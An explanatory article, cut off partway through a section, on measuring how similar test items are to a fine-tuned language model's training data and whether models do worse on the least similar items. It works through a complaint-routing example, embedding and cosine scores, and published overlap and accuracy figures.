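# How fine-tuned language models perform on test inputs unlike their training data

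## What does it mean for a test input to be far from the training data?

The developer of a language model first pretrains it to predict text from an enormous, mixed collection of documents. Fine-tuning is the further training of this base model on a smaller set of examples of some task or behaviour. Those examples can't cover everything, so the fine-tuned model will eventually receive inputs that resemble none of them. To study how it performs on such inputs, researchers usually score each test item's similarity to the training data and compare the results for high and low scores.

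Suppose a seller of kitchen appliances has 10,000 old complaints, each labelled with the department that handled it: defects, safety, delivery or billing. The seller fine-tunes a base model on these complaints to route new ones. One training complaint reads, "The toaster burns one side of the bread and leaves the other white." Three messages then arrive that are not in the training data. The first rewords the toaster complaint as "My toaster only browns half of each slice." In the second, somebody complains that a bank took a transfer fee twice. The third is a complaint about a leaking kettle, written in rhyming couplets. The bank complaint seems far from the training data in subject and the poem seems far in style, but neither is necessarily hard to route.

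### Why a random test set resembles the training set

Before fine-tuning, the seller holds back some of the complaints, say 2,000, as a test set. A model can reproduce answers it saw in training, so only unseen complaints give a fair idea of how it will do on new ones. The seller can choose the test set by shuffling all the complaints and splitting them in two. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on natural language processing, describes this kind of random split as the typical way to test a model after fine-tuning.

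Shuffling the data before splitting it tends to put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Suppose a bad batch of toasters produced four almost identical complaints, and one of them lands in the test set. If the test set holds 20% of the data, the chance that the other three all land there too is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. There is therefore about a 99.2% chance that the training set contains at least one near-copy of the test complaint.

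Real datasets contain many such copies. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), three annotators looked for training questions that paraphrased a test question and had the same answer. They found them for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions, according to the figures that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found duplicates or near-duplicates in the training data for 35.19% of test items and 35.38% of items in the validation set, which is also held out from training. These rates are so close that an unlucky split probably didn't cause the overlap. The copies are spread evenly through the whole collection, so splitting it again would not remove them.

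The overlap can inflate a model's test score. In *ReLaG* (2026), which concerns biological sequences rather than text, 98.4% of test samples had a close relative in training under a random split. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.86 on that test set and 0.74 on data meant to represent real use. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) list among the field's recurring concerns that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent real use poorly. They add that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. If the seller expects next year's complaints to resemble last year's, including the near-copies, a random split measures what the seller wants to know.

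### Texts as points in space

Researchers measure how near a test complaint is to a training complaint by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Embeddings are designed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A list of two numbers can be shown as a point on a sheet of paper. For example, the point's distance to the right could be the number of words about appliances in a complaint, and its height the number of words about money. A toaster complaint with nine appliance words and one money word is then at (9, 1), its rewording might be at (8, 2), and the bank complaint is at (1, 9). If we draw an arrow from (0, 0) to each point, the two toaster arrows almost overlap, while the bank arrow points nearly straight up.

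Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and their lengths don't affect it. It is 0.99 for the two toaster complaints, and 0.22 for the original toaster complaint and the bank complaint. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show why length doesn't matter using counts from Wikipedia of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near other words. Together, these three words occur about twice as often near "information" as near "digital", but in nearly the same proportions, so the cosine between "information" and "digital" is 0.996. The cosine between "information" and "cherry" is 0.018.

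Modern embeddings use the same geometry, but a neural network learns the numbers from large amounts of text instead of counting words. Each embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has a clear meaning. *A Novel Mathematical Framework for Objective Characterization of Ideas* (2024) used embeddings of 3,072 numbers to compare a sentence about a comfortable, ergonomic chair with three others. The similarity was 0.6 for a rewording, 0.3 for a sentence about a desk and 0.02 for one about an LED light.

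Most people would give the same ordering, but cosine does not always match people's judgment. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) took two long sentences about grant funding that differed by two words and had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. A complaint that the toaster does *not* switch off may therefore score as very similar to a message that it does. A given score also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) advises researchers to report the average cosine of random pairs first, because if unrelated texts already score 0.9, similarity in meaning can raise the score only slightly.

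Style also affects where a text's embedding falls. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) compared texts on one topic in different styles and found that style, like topic, affects how widely embeddings scatter. Poetry seems especially hard for embedding models to handle. *MiqraBERT* (2026) fine-tuned an embedding model to find parallel passages in the Hebrew Bible, and it did far better on narrative than on verse, where parallel passages often share structure or sound but few words. The embedding of the kettle poem could well be far from that of a prose complaint about the same leak.

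### Four things that "far" can mean

A low cosine is only one sense in which an input can be far from the training data. The input may also come from a different source, it may arrive after the rule for the correct answer has changed, or it may simply be hard. People use "far", "out-of-distribution" and "hard" loosely for all of these. With the seller's complaints they come apart:

| Message | Unlike the examples? | Different source? | Changed rule? | Hard in itself? |
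|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toaster complaint, reworded | no | no | no | no |
| A regular customer's kettle poem | yes | no | no | no |
| A toaster complaint from customers of a rival the seller has bought | no | yes | no | no |
| The old toaster complaint, after the seller moves burnt bread from defects to safety | no | no | yes | no |
| "The lever was cracked when I opened the box" | no | no | no | yes |
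| The bank complaint | yes | yes | no | no |

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same process as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. An in-distribution input can still look unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a seller randomly splits 10,000 customer complaints into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, and only one complaint is written as a poem. The poem has a one-in-five chance of landing in the test set, where it would still be in-distribution because it came from the seller's customers through the same inbox as the rest. Ranking the test complaints by similarity to the training data doesn't show that any are OOD either, since 200 of them will form the least similar tenth even if all 2,000 are about toasters. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) built test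 sets from the rarest-looking items in existing datasets, but noted that "none of the examples are truly OOD" because each dataset's items had all been collected by the same procedure.

The lowest-scoring tenth is still an unusual group, because somebody picked it for being unusual, but picking it from a random test set doesn't change the training data. If the seller instead trained only on prose and kept all the verse for the test, the training and test sets would have different distributions.

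Two probabilities make the distinction exact. Write p(x) for the probability that the inbox receives complaint x, and p(y|x) for the probability that y is the correct department for it. The process that generates labelled complaints is the product of the two:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

*Covariate shift* is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. In the example, the clerk receives different complaints but would still route each one by the old rule. This is the most common kind of shift in the studies that *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* reviewed. It doesn't have to involve unfamiliar text, as the rival in the table shows. If the rival sold only toasters, the new mix of complaints would differ from the old one, but every message would still have close neighbours among the training examples.

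Real complaints undergo covariate shift too. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), cites evidence that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the language of these drafts is measurably different, though the underlying grievances may not have changed.

Test inputs from a plainly different source than the training data may lower a model's accuracy a great deal or not at all. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. A detector based on how probable each text was under another language model separated the two sources almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.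 Yet RoBERTa's accuracy was 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the film reviews. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the sentence pairs came from a new source. These models were small by today's standards.

Part of the reason may be the distinction Arora and his co-authors draw between a text's background features, such as genre, and the features that bear on its label. Rewriting the kettle complaint in verse changes its genre but keeps the leak, which the label depends on. A complaint that the bank has frozen an account is a harder case than one about a double fee, because none of the seller's four departments is the right label.

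When p(y|x) changes, the labelling rule has changed, so the same text can need a different label. If the seller decides that burnt bread is a fire risk and belongs to safety, the original toaster complaint has a cosine of 1 with a training example, but that example's label is now wrong. The CFPB made a similar change on April 24, 2017, when, according to its *Release notes*, it regrouped the products and issues that consumers choose from on its complaint form but left older complaints in their original categories. An earlier revision of the form had removed "Repaying your loan" from the student loan issues and added "Can't pay my loan". A model trained on complaints from before such a change would keep predicting categories that no longer exist.

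The rule can also depend on context. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The paper calls this change label shift or concept shift. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), however, label shift means that some answers become more or less common overall, and concept shift means that p(y|x) changes. The term "changed labelling rule" avoids this ambiguity.

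An input can be difficult without being far from the training data. The message about the cracked lever is short and ordinary, and many training messages resemble it, but an experienced clerk would still hesitate over whether to send it to defects or delivery. A message can also be hard because it takes several steps to work out, as when the right department depends on whether a warranty has expired and the customer gives only the dates. The kettle poem is unlike the training messages but easy, because the right department is clear once a reader understands that the kettle leaks.

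In collected data, test problems that are less similar to the training data also tend to be harder. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test problems, meaning training items that are worded differently from a test problem but teach what is needed to solve it. They found that easier programming problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. So when a model does worse on low-similarity problems, the reason may be that those problems would have been harder anyway.

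### Fine-tuning data and pretraining data

The seller's 8,000 training complaints are a tiny part of the text that went into the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main stage of pretraining and 45 billion in all the later training that turns the model into an assistant, a ratio of about 130 to 1. A company's own fine-tuning set is usually far smaller still. Every test input therefore has two distances, one to the fine-tuning examples and one to the pretraining text, which can be very different. The bank complaint resembles nothing in the seller's files, but a large web collection probably holds thousands of complaints about bank fees and plenty of comic verse.

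This may be why fine-tuned models often cope with inputs that their fine-tuning did not cover. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, says that language models tolerate mild covariate shift because their training data is broad, but warns that performance can drop abruptly under severe shift, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon. The same breadth makes it hard to find an input that is new to the model in every sense. To create such inputs, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which were expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and then put typos into the test stories.

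With a commercial model, the seller can measure only one of the two distances, because the developer has usually not published the pretraining text. Open data help, but embedding them takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues had the whole Olmo 3 corpus available, and embedded all of its post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data. This still took eight high-end processors about two days.

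## How is similarity to the training data scored?

The seller wants to find the test complaints that are least like the 8,000 training complaints. The usual method is to embed every complaint, find the training complaints nearest to each test complaint, and combine their cosine similarities to it into a single score. The seller can then sort the test complaints by score and take, say, the lowest tenth as the low-similarity split. The choices made at each step can change which complaints fall in that tenth.

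### Choosing the text to embed

A training example has an input and an answer, which for the seller are a complaint and a department. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) measured overlap in eleven datasets. They embedded only the inputs, because in their tasks the answer should follow from the input. In *GRAD*, which used maths problems, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) embedded each training question together with its worked reasoning and answer as one text.

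Even when the reasoning is added, the search can match problems more by subject than by method. One test question in *GRAD* asks for the total price of two sandwiches, one of which costs three times as much as the other. The search returned two problems about restaurant bills, which match the question better in subject than in calculation. In one, both meals were half price. In the other, one diner's bill was twice the other's, and the solver had to work out an unknown price.

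Long texts are also a problem because most embedding models ignore any text beyond a fixed length. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) therefore split a pretraining corpus of 134 million documents into about 3.5 billion overlapping segments of 50 words. They expected segment length to be critical to the results but did not test other lengths. They also note that any template wrapped around the text must be the same for training and test items, or even an exact copy of a training example will not get a cosine similarity of 1.

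### Comparing two embeddings

For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. Researchers often normalise the embeddings first, dividing each one by its own length. Every arrow then has length 1, so the cosine equals u · v.

Some papers report distances instead of cosines. For normalised embeddings this makes no difference to the ranking, as Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, shows from the identity

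‖u − v‖² = 2 (1 − cos(u, v))

For example, a cosine of 0.82 always corresponds to a distance of 0.6. The training complaint with the highest cosine is therefore also the nearest.

Comparing 2,000 test complaints with 8,000 training complaints means calculating 16 million cosines, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. With billions of training texts, researchers often use search software that finds most of the nearest neighbours without checking every text.

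### From many neighbours to one score

The simplest score keeps only the closest training example. If x is a test item and x₁, …, xₙ are the training examples, its nearest-neighbour similarity is

s_max(x) = the largest of cos(x, x₁), …, cos(x, xₙ)

The alternative is to average over the k closest examples, a set written N_k(x):

s_k(x) = (1/k) · Σ cos(x, xᵢ), summed over the examples xᵢ in N_k(x)

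Kambhatla and colleagues call this score InsSim and set k to 5.

The maximum and the mean of five can rank test items differently. Suppose item A is a complaint about a leaking kettle, and the training data has many of these. Its five nearest neighbours have cosines of 0.82, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.64. Item B rewords the only training complaint about a waffle iron, and its neighbours have cosines of 0.84, 0.41, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36. B is closer to the training data by the maximum (0.84 against 0.82), but A is much closer by the mean of five (0.72 against 0.48). Averaging just the top two is enough to put A ahead.

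The better order depends on how the seller suspects the model produces its answers. One near-copy may be enough for a model to reproduce a remembered answer, and the maximum will detect it. If the model needs several examples to learn how to handle a kind of complaint, the mean is more informative. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to reward a model for giving varied answers to the same problem. It averages a mean cosine, which is high for an answer that follows the common pattern, with a maximum cosine, which is high for a near-duplicate. An average of this kind gives 0.77 for item A and 0.66 for item B.

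Kernel density estimation avoids choosing k. Every training example contributes to the score, but near ones contribute more:

density(x) = (1/n) · Σ K_h(x, xᵢ), summed over all n training examples

The kernel K_h turns a distance into a contribution. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which (leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking) is

K_h(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2h²))

The bandwidth h sets how fast the contribution fades with distance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 0.1 as a narrow setting, tuned to pick out test questions that they had planted in the training data, and 0.5 as a wide one. Applied to the five neighbours of items A and B, these two bandwidths give opposite orders:

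| Score | Item A | Item B | Closer to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine | 0.82 | 0.84 | B |
| Mean of five cosines | 0.72 | 0.48 | A |
| Gaussian density, h = 0.1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | B |
| Gaussian density, h = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.17 | A |

With the narrow bandwidth, the density score depends almost entirely on the nearest neighbour, so it behaves like the maximum similarity. The other four neighbours also contribute when the bandwidth is wide.

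A wide bandwidth has a drawback when the sum includes all 8,000 complaints. Suppose that, apart from the five nearest, the other 7,995 each have a cosine of only 0.1 with item A. Together they add about 218 to the sum, while the five nearest add 1.7. The score then mostly reflects how close item A is to the bulk of the data rather than to its nearest neighbours. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had this problem with their billions of segments, so they also reported the density from the nearest neighbours separately.

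### Scores that use words or probabilities

Jaccard similarity scores two texts without embeddings. It is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The toaster complaint ("The toaster burns one side of the bread and leaves the other white") and its rewording ("My toaster only browns half of each slice") share only "toaster" and "of" out of 17 distinct words, so they score 0.12. Low word overlap therefore doesn't rule out a close paraphrase. This limits what word-based checks can establish, including the one in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026), which found low lexical similarity between all combinations of the paper's training and test sets.

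Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Godbole and Jia used a closely related quantity, the likelihood of a text under a pretrained model, to find their rarest-looking items. The base model's perplexity mostly reflects how unusual a complaint is compared with the pretraining text, but if the model is further trained on the seller's complaints, its perplexity also reflects those complaints. Perplexity also tends to fall as texts get longer, because later tokens have more context, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

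### Scores for whole datasets

To score how similar an entire test set is to the training data, Gabouj and colleagues averaged each test problem's two highest cosine similarities, then averaged these means over the dataset. They used the results to rank six benchmarks, from a set of school maths problems (most similar) to a set of university science and logic questions (least similar).

Other scores compare the two collections as distributions:

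- The Wasserstein distance treats each collection as a pile of earth spread over the embedding space. It is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). If 80% of the old complaints are about toasters and 20% about kettles, and the new ones are split evenly, the divergence of the new mix from the old is 0.22. It becomes infinite if the new complaints include a type that never occurred among the old ones.
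- MAUVE sorts the embeddings of both collections into clusters and compares how much of each collection falls in each cluster, using KL divergences to mixtures of the two. A score near 1 means that the collections closely match.

A single similarity score for a whole test set cannot show which items are unlike the training data. The score could be moderate because every item is moderately unfamiliar, or because half the items are near-copies of training examples and the other half are unlike any of them.

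### General embeddings or the model's own

The seller can take embeddings from a general-purpose model or from the model that was fine-tuned to route complaints. As a language model processes a text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states, which can also serve as embeddings.

Kambhatla and colleagues tried both general and task-specific embeddings. They took the general embeddings from SimCSE, a model trained to represent sentences. For the task-specific ones, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on each dataset and used its hidden states. The task-specific embeddings gave higher similarities on every dataset. On a set of news articles sorted by topic, the average InsSim was 0.751 with general embeddings and 0.906 with task-specific ones. On a set of yes/no commonsense questions, the averages were 0.520 and 0.900.

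The nearest training questions also differed between general and task-specific embeddings. One test question was about who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government. With general embeddings, the nearest training question was about who heads the executive branch. With task-specific embeddings, it was about who began the Reformed movement in Zurich. That question has little in common with the test question except that the answer to both is a person, which is relevant to a model that has learned to pick out answers from a passage.

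Fine-tuning seems to make a model represent texts as similar when the task calls for the same answer. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the nearest training example had the same label as the test item 46% of the time with general embeddings and 89% with task-specific ones. RoBERTa-large itself got 90% right. This is a reason to be cautious about using task-specific embeddings to test whether unfamiliar inputs are harder. If the fine-tuned routing model mistakes a safety complaint for a billing complaint, its hidden states may place the message close to the billing complaints, so the error the seller is trying to explain can itself give the message a high similarity score. A general embedding model doesn't depend on the routing model's mistakes, but it may group complaints by features irrelevant to the choice of department.

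The choice of embedding model doesn't always matter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared a small general model with the hidden states of Llama 2, the language model they had fine-tuned, and found no significant difference in small-scale tests. They had added copies and paraphrases of test questions to the training data, and such near-copies probably end up close together under almost any reasonable embedding. The general model also took far less compute to run.

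### Why a cosine of 0.7 has no fixed meaning

Cosines from different embedding models are on different scales. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the average cosine of random sentence pairs in nineteen models. It was 0.018 in all-MiniLM-L6, 0.308 in BGE-large, 0.696 in E5-large and 0.996 in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.7 therefore suggests a close match in all-MiniLM-L6, but it is typical of random pairs in E5-large and far below average in GPT-2.

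This is because some models produce embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, all pointing in roughly the same direction. In the earlier two-number example, the toaster complaint at (9, 1) and the bank complaint at (1, 9) had a cosine of 0.22. If we give both a third number, 100, they become (9, 1, 100) and (1, 9, 100). The complaints still differ by the same amounts, but their cosine is now 0.994. The toaster complaint and its rewording, at (8, 2, 100), have a cosine of 0.9999. The rewording still ranks first, but its cosine is less than 0.01 higher than that of the unrelated bank complaint.

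A shift like this changes the scale of the similarity scores without necessarily making their order less accurate. The order is affected more when a few directions account for most of the variation between embeddings, because differences in those directions then largely determine the score. In GPT-2, one of the embedding's 768 numbers accounts for 41% of the variance. Parupudi compared cosine with eighteen other measures on pairs of sentences that people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. On the nine models with the most concentrated variance, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. The gain was 0.001 on the other ten, which include most of the models built for comparing texts. E5-large is in this second group despite its high cosines between random texts.

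For the seller, a low-similarity split made by taking the lowest-scoring tenth is therefore fairly safe with a standard embedding model. A fixed cutoff is riskier, because a rule that treats any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9 as near-duplicates may suit one model and be useless with another. How many of the pairs it finds are true duplicates is a separate question.

Text length can also affect the cosine, as indicated by the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Format can affect it too. If the seller puts the same long instruction in front of every complaint, the texts share most of their words and their cosines are likely to rise. If only the training complaints have the instruction, the cosines are likely to fall. Word frequency can also distort the cosine, at least for single words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding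 Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that cosines from the language model BERT underestimate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgment.

Nearest-neighbour scores depend on the size of the training set, even when the embedding model and the kind of text stay the same. A bigger set gives each test item more chances of a close match. Kambhatla and colleagues found that the average InsSim on the news articles rose from 0.546 with 1,000 training examples to 0.751 with the full training set. Two companies that fine-tune on different amounts of data therefore can't compare their raw scores directly.

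### When cosine is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It studies simple recommender systems, which learn a list of numbers u for each user and a list v for each film. The system predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product u · v, without normalising the lists.

Suppose a user is at (6, 1) and two films are at (1, 2) and (2, −1). The predicted scores are 8 and 11, and the cosine between the films is 0. Dividing every user's first number by 3 and multiplying every film's first number by 3 moves the user to (2, 1) and the films to (3, 2) and (6, −1). The predicted scores don't change, but the cosine between the films rises to 0.73. Under one of the two common training objectives that Steck and colleagues analysed, both versions are equally good solutions, so the data don't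 determine whether the two films are similar. In an extreme case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of films exactly 0. The second objective rules out this kind of rescaling because it penalises the size of the user and film numbers separately.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because their training combines several methods that can each affect the scale of the numbers. Bouhsine accepts the result but blames the training objective rather than cosine similarity. If every film's list must have length 1 during training, the numbers can't be stretched arbitrarily without breaking that rule, as long as the lists point in enough different directions. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles.

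Standard sentence-embedding models are usually trained by comparing normalised embeddings, so this objection applies much less to them than to the hidden states of a language model trained to predict text. This is another reason to use the general embeddings. However, their cosines may not measure the similarity the seller cares about, as the earlier example of negation shows.

### Setting the scale with two anchors

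One way to make scores easier to interpret is to measure two reference points with the same embedding model. The lower anchor is a held-out sample from the same source as the training data, which shows how far apart items are when nothing has changed. The upper anchor is an unrelated corpus. A natural formula for the position of a new set between them is

calibrated distance = (d − d_same) / (d_unrelated − d_same)

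where d is the new set's distance from the training data, and d_same and d_unrelated are the distances of the two anchors.

Suppose the seller uses 1 minus the average nearest-neighbour cosine as the distance. With one embedding model, the cosine is 0.80 for held-out complaints, 0.20 for encyclopedia paragraphs and 0.65 for the rival company's complaints. The rival's complaints are then 25% of the way from the lower anchor (the held-out complaints) to the upper one (the encyclopedia paragraphs). With a model whose embeddings are more crowded together, the three cosines might be 0.95, 0.75 and 0.90. The rival's complaints are still at 25%, although their cosine has risen from 0.65 to 0.90.

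In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used two anchors of this kind for images. They fine-tuned models that process both pictures and text, using 23,578 synthetic puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few example pictures. To check that better test scores did not come from memorised pictures, they embedded the training and test images with a separate image model, SigLIP, and normalised the embeddings. For each of the five sources of training puzzles, they set 0% as the distance to held-out images from that source and 100% as the distance to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

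Shabtay and colleagues left out tests built from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes that was also one of the training sources. Those tests were at a distance of only 8% from the nearest training source, and 93% of their images had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with some training image. The remaining benchmarks were at distances of 70% to 170%.

The percentages depend on the choice of anchors. Photographs are very unlike drawings of polygons and grids, so 70% is a long way here, but the same benchmark would get a different figure if the upper anchor were a collection of diagrams. The distances in *Watch and Learn* are also between the centres of collections, so a benchmark could be far away on average and still contain some near-copies of training images. The distances describe only how the pictures look, and images may be far apart even when the puzzles require much the same skill.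 For example, one training source required arithmetic with numbers at the corners of a triangle, and one benchmark required combining a blue number and a red number.

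## Do fine-tuned models do worse on the test items least like their training data?

The seller runs the fine-tuned model on all 2,000 test complaints and marks each answer right or wrong. To find out whether the model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar complaints, the seller can sort the complaints by their similarity to the training data and compare accuracy on the most and least similar ones, without changing the model or its training data. Studies that sort a test set this way have usually found lower scores on the least similar items. But the gap ranges from more than 60 points to almost nothing, and in some groups of items, models do worse on the most similar ones.

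### Cutting up a finished test set

The seller can divide the sorted list by rank, into quarters or tenths, or at fixed similarity scores such as 0.25 and 0.5. Dividing by rank sets how many complaints are in each group, but not how unusual they are. With a fixed score, every complaint below the cutoff is unlike the training data, but there may be only a handful of them.

Accuracy in a small group is unreliable. If a model has a true accuracy of p, the accuracy it gets on n complaints has a standard error of

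√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. For a model that is right 90% of the time:

| Group | Complaints | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 2,000 | ±1.3 points |
| A quarter | 500 | ±2.6 points |
| A tenth | 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 20 complaints below a fixed score | 20 | about ±13 points |

The lowest and highest tenths therefore have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

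Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, split the same test sets both at fixed similarity scores and into quarters ranked by similarity. They fine-tuned BERT, an early and small language model, on four datasets. They measured similarity as the cosine between the word counts of a test item and those of its nearest training item, ignoring very common words. One dataset, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". With splits at fixed scores, accuracy was 85.0% on sentences scoring below 0.25 and 96.8% on those above 0.75. With splits into quarters, it was 92.8% in the least similar quarter and 92.9% in the most similar.

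The 85.0% accuracy is based on 1.1% of the test set, or about 20 sentences. The model got three of them wrong, so its true accuracy on such sentences could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The quarters contain about 450 sentences each, so their accuracy figures are much more precise. However, the least similar quarter includes every sentence with a similarity score up to 0.365, so a weakness on only the few sentences least like the training data would hardly affect its average.

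On two of the other datasets, where the model had to find names in scientific text, scores rose steadily from quarter to quarter. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the names the model found that were correct) with recall (the share of the true names that it found).

| Test set and measure | Least similar quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
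| Gene names, F1 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Chemical names in patents, F1 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Texts about protein interactions, F1 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Texts about protein interactions, accuracy | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Film review sentences, accuracy | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |

When the gene test set is split at fixed similarity scores, F1 rises from 74.5 below 0.25 to 87.1 between 0.5 and 0.75, then falls to 78.5 above 0.75. Only 47 of the 5,000 test sentences were in that top group, and many were fragments such as copyright lines. The fall came mainly from six cases where the model missed a gene name even though its training data contained an exact copy of the sentence.

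For the texts about protein interactions, F1 rose slightly with similarity to the training data, while accuracy fell by more than 11 points. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of labels may be responsible, since half of the training texts were relevant but only about 15% of the test texts were, and the relevant ones scored slightly higher on similarity. The mix can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model was about equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant texts overall. The precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the irrelevant texts in the least similar quarter and about 25% in the most similar.

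The largest drops in *Memorization vs. Generalization* came from dividing a dataset differently rather than from sorting it. The AIMed collection of protein interactions draws several items from each document, and sometimes from a single sentence, so a random split puts items from the same document in both the training and test sets. When Elangovan and colleagues kept all of a document's items in the same set, the average word similarity between test and training items fell from 97% to 67%, and the F1 of BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, fell from 77.9 to 64.4. Two other kinds of network lost 13 and 14 points. Changing the split also changes the training data, so these drops are not directly comparable with the gaps between quarters.

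### When a similar question gives away the answer

Similarity matters most when the answer is a particular fact. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* found paraphrases of about 30% of test questions in the training data and compared how models did on questions with and without such overlap. For each dataset, annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. In 81 of 100 sampled matches, the two questions differed by only a word or two.

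That gives three groups of test questions. Some have a paraphrase in the training data, some share only their answer with a training question, and some share neither. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly matched a correct one on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries:

| System | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|
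| Fusion-in-Decoder, which first retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, which answers without looking anything up | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, which also answers without looking anything up | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the nearest training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The system in the last row finds the training question whose embedding is closest to the test question and repeats its answer. It can only give answers from the training data, yet it scored 26.7% on the whole test set, compared with 26.5% for BART. On a second dataset, TriviaQA, copying scored 28.9% and BART scored 26.7%. BART's overall score is therefore poor evidence that it can answer new questions. A baseline like this is an easy check on any test set, because if copying does nearly as well as the model, a good score requires little more than remembering the training data.

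The seller should probably expect smaller gaps than these. A model that answers without looking anything up can give only facts it learned in pretraining or fine-tuning, however well it understands the question. Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look facts up, lost much less. The seller's model needs no new facts of this kind, because it only chooses among four departments and has seen thousands of examples with those labels. The questions with no overlap may also be harder in themselves. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear somewhere in the training data, so that group is left with the rarer ones.

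### When the nearest example has a different label

Kambhatla and colleagues extended the copying baseline to classification, where each item gets one of a few labels. The comparison below includes eight of their eleven datasets. For each dataset, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, used general-purpose embeddings to find the training example nearest to each test item, and checked whether the two had the same correct label. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, copying the nearest label was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 95.4% for RoBERTa-large and about 26% for random guessing. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people a sentence refers to, copying was right 51.8% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

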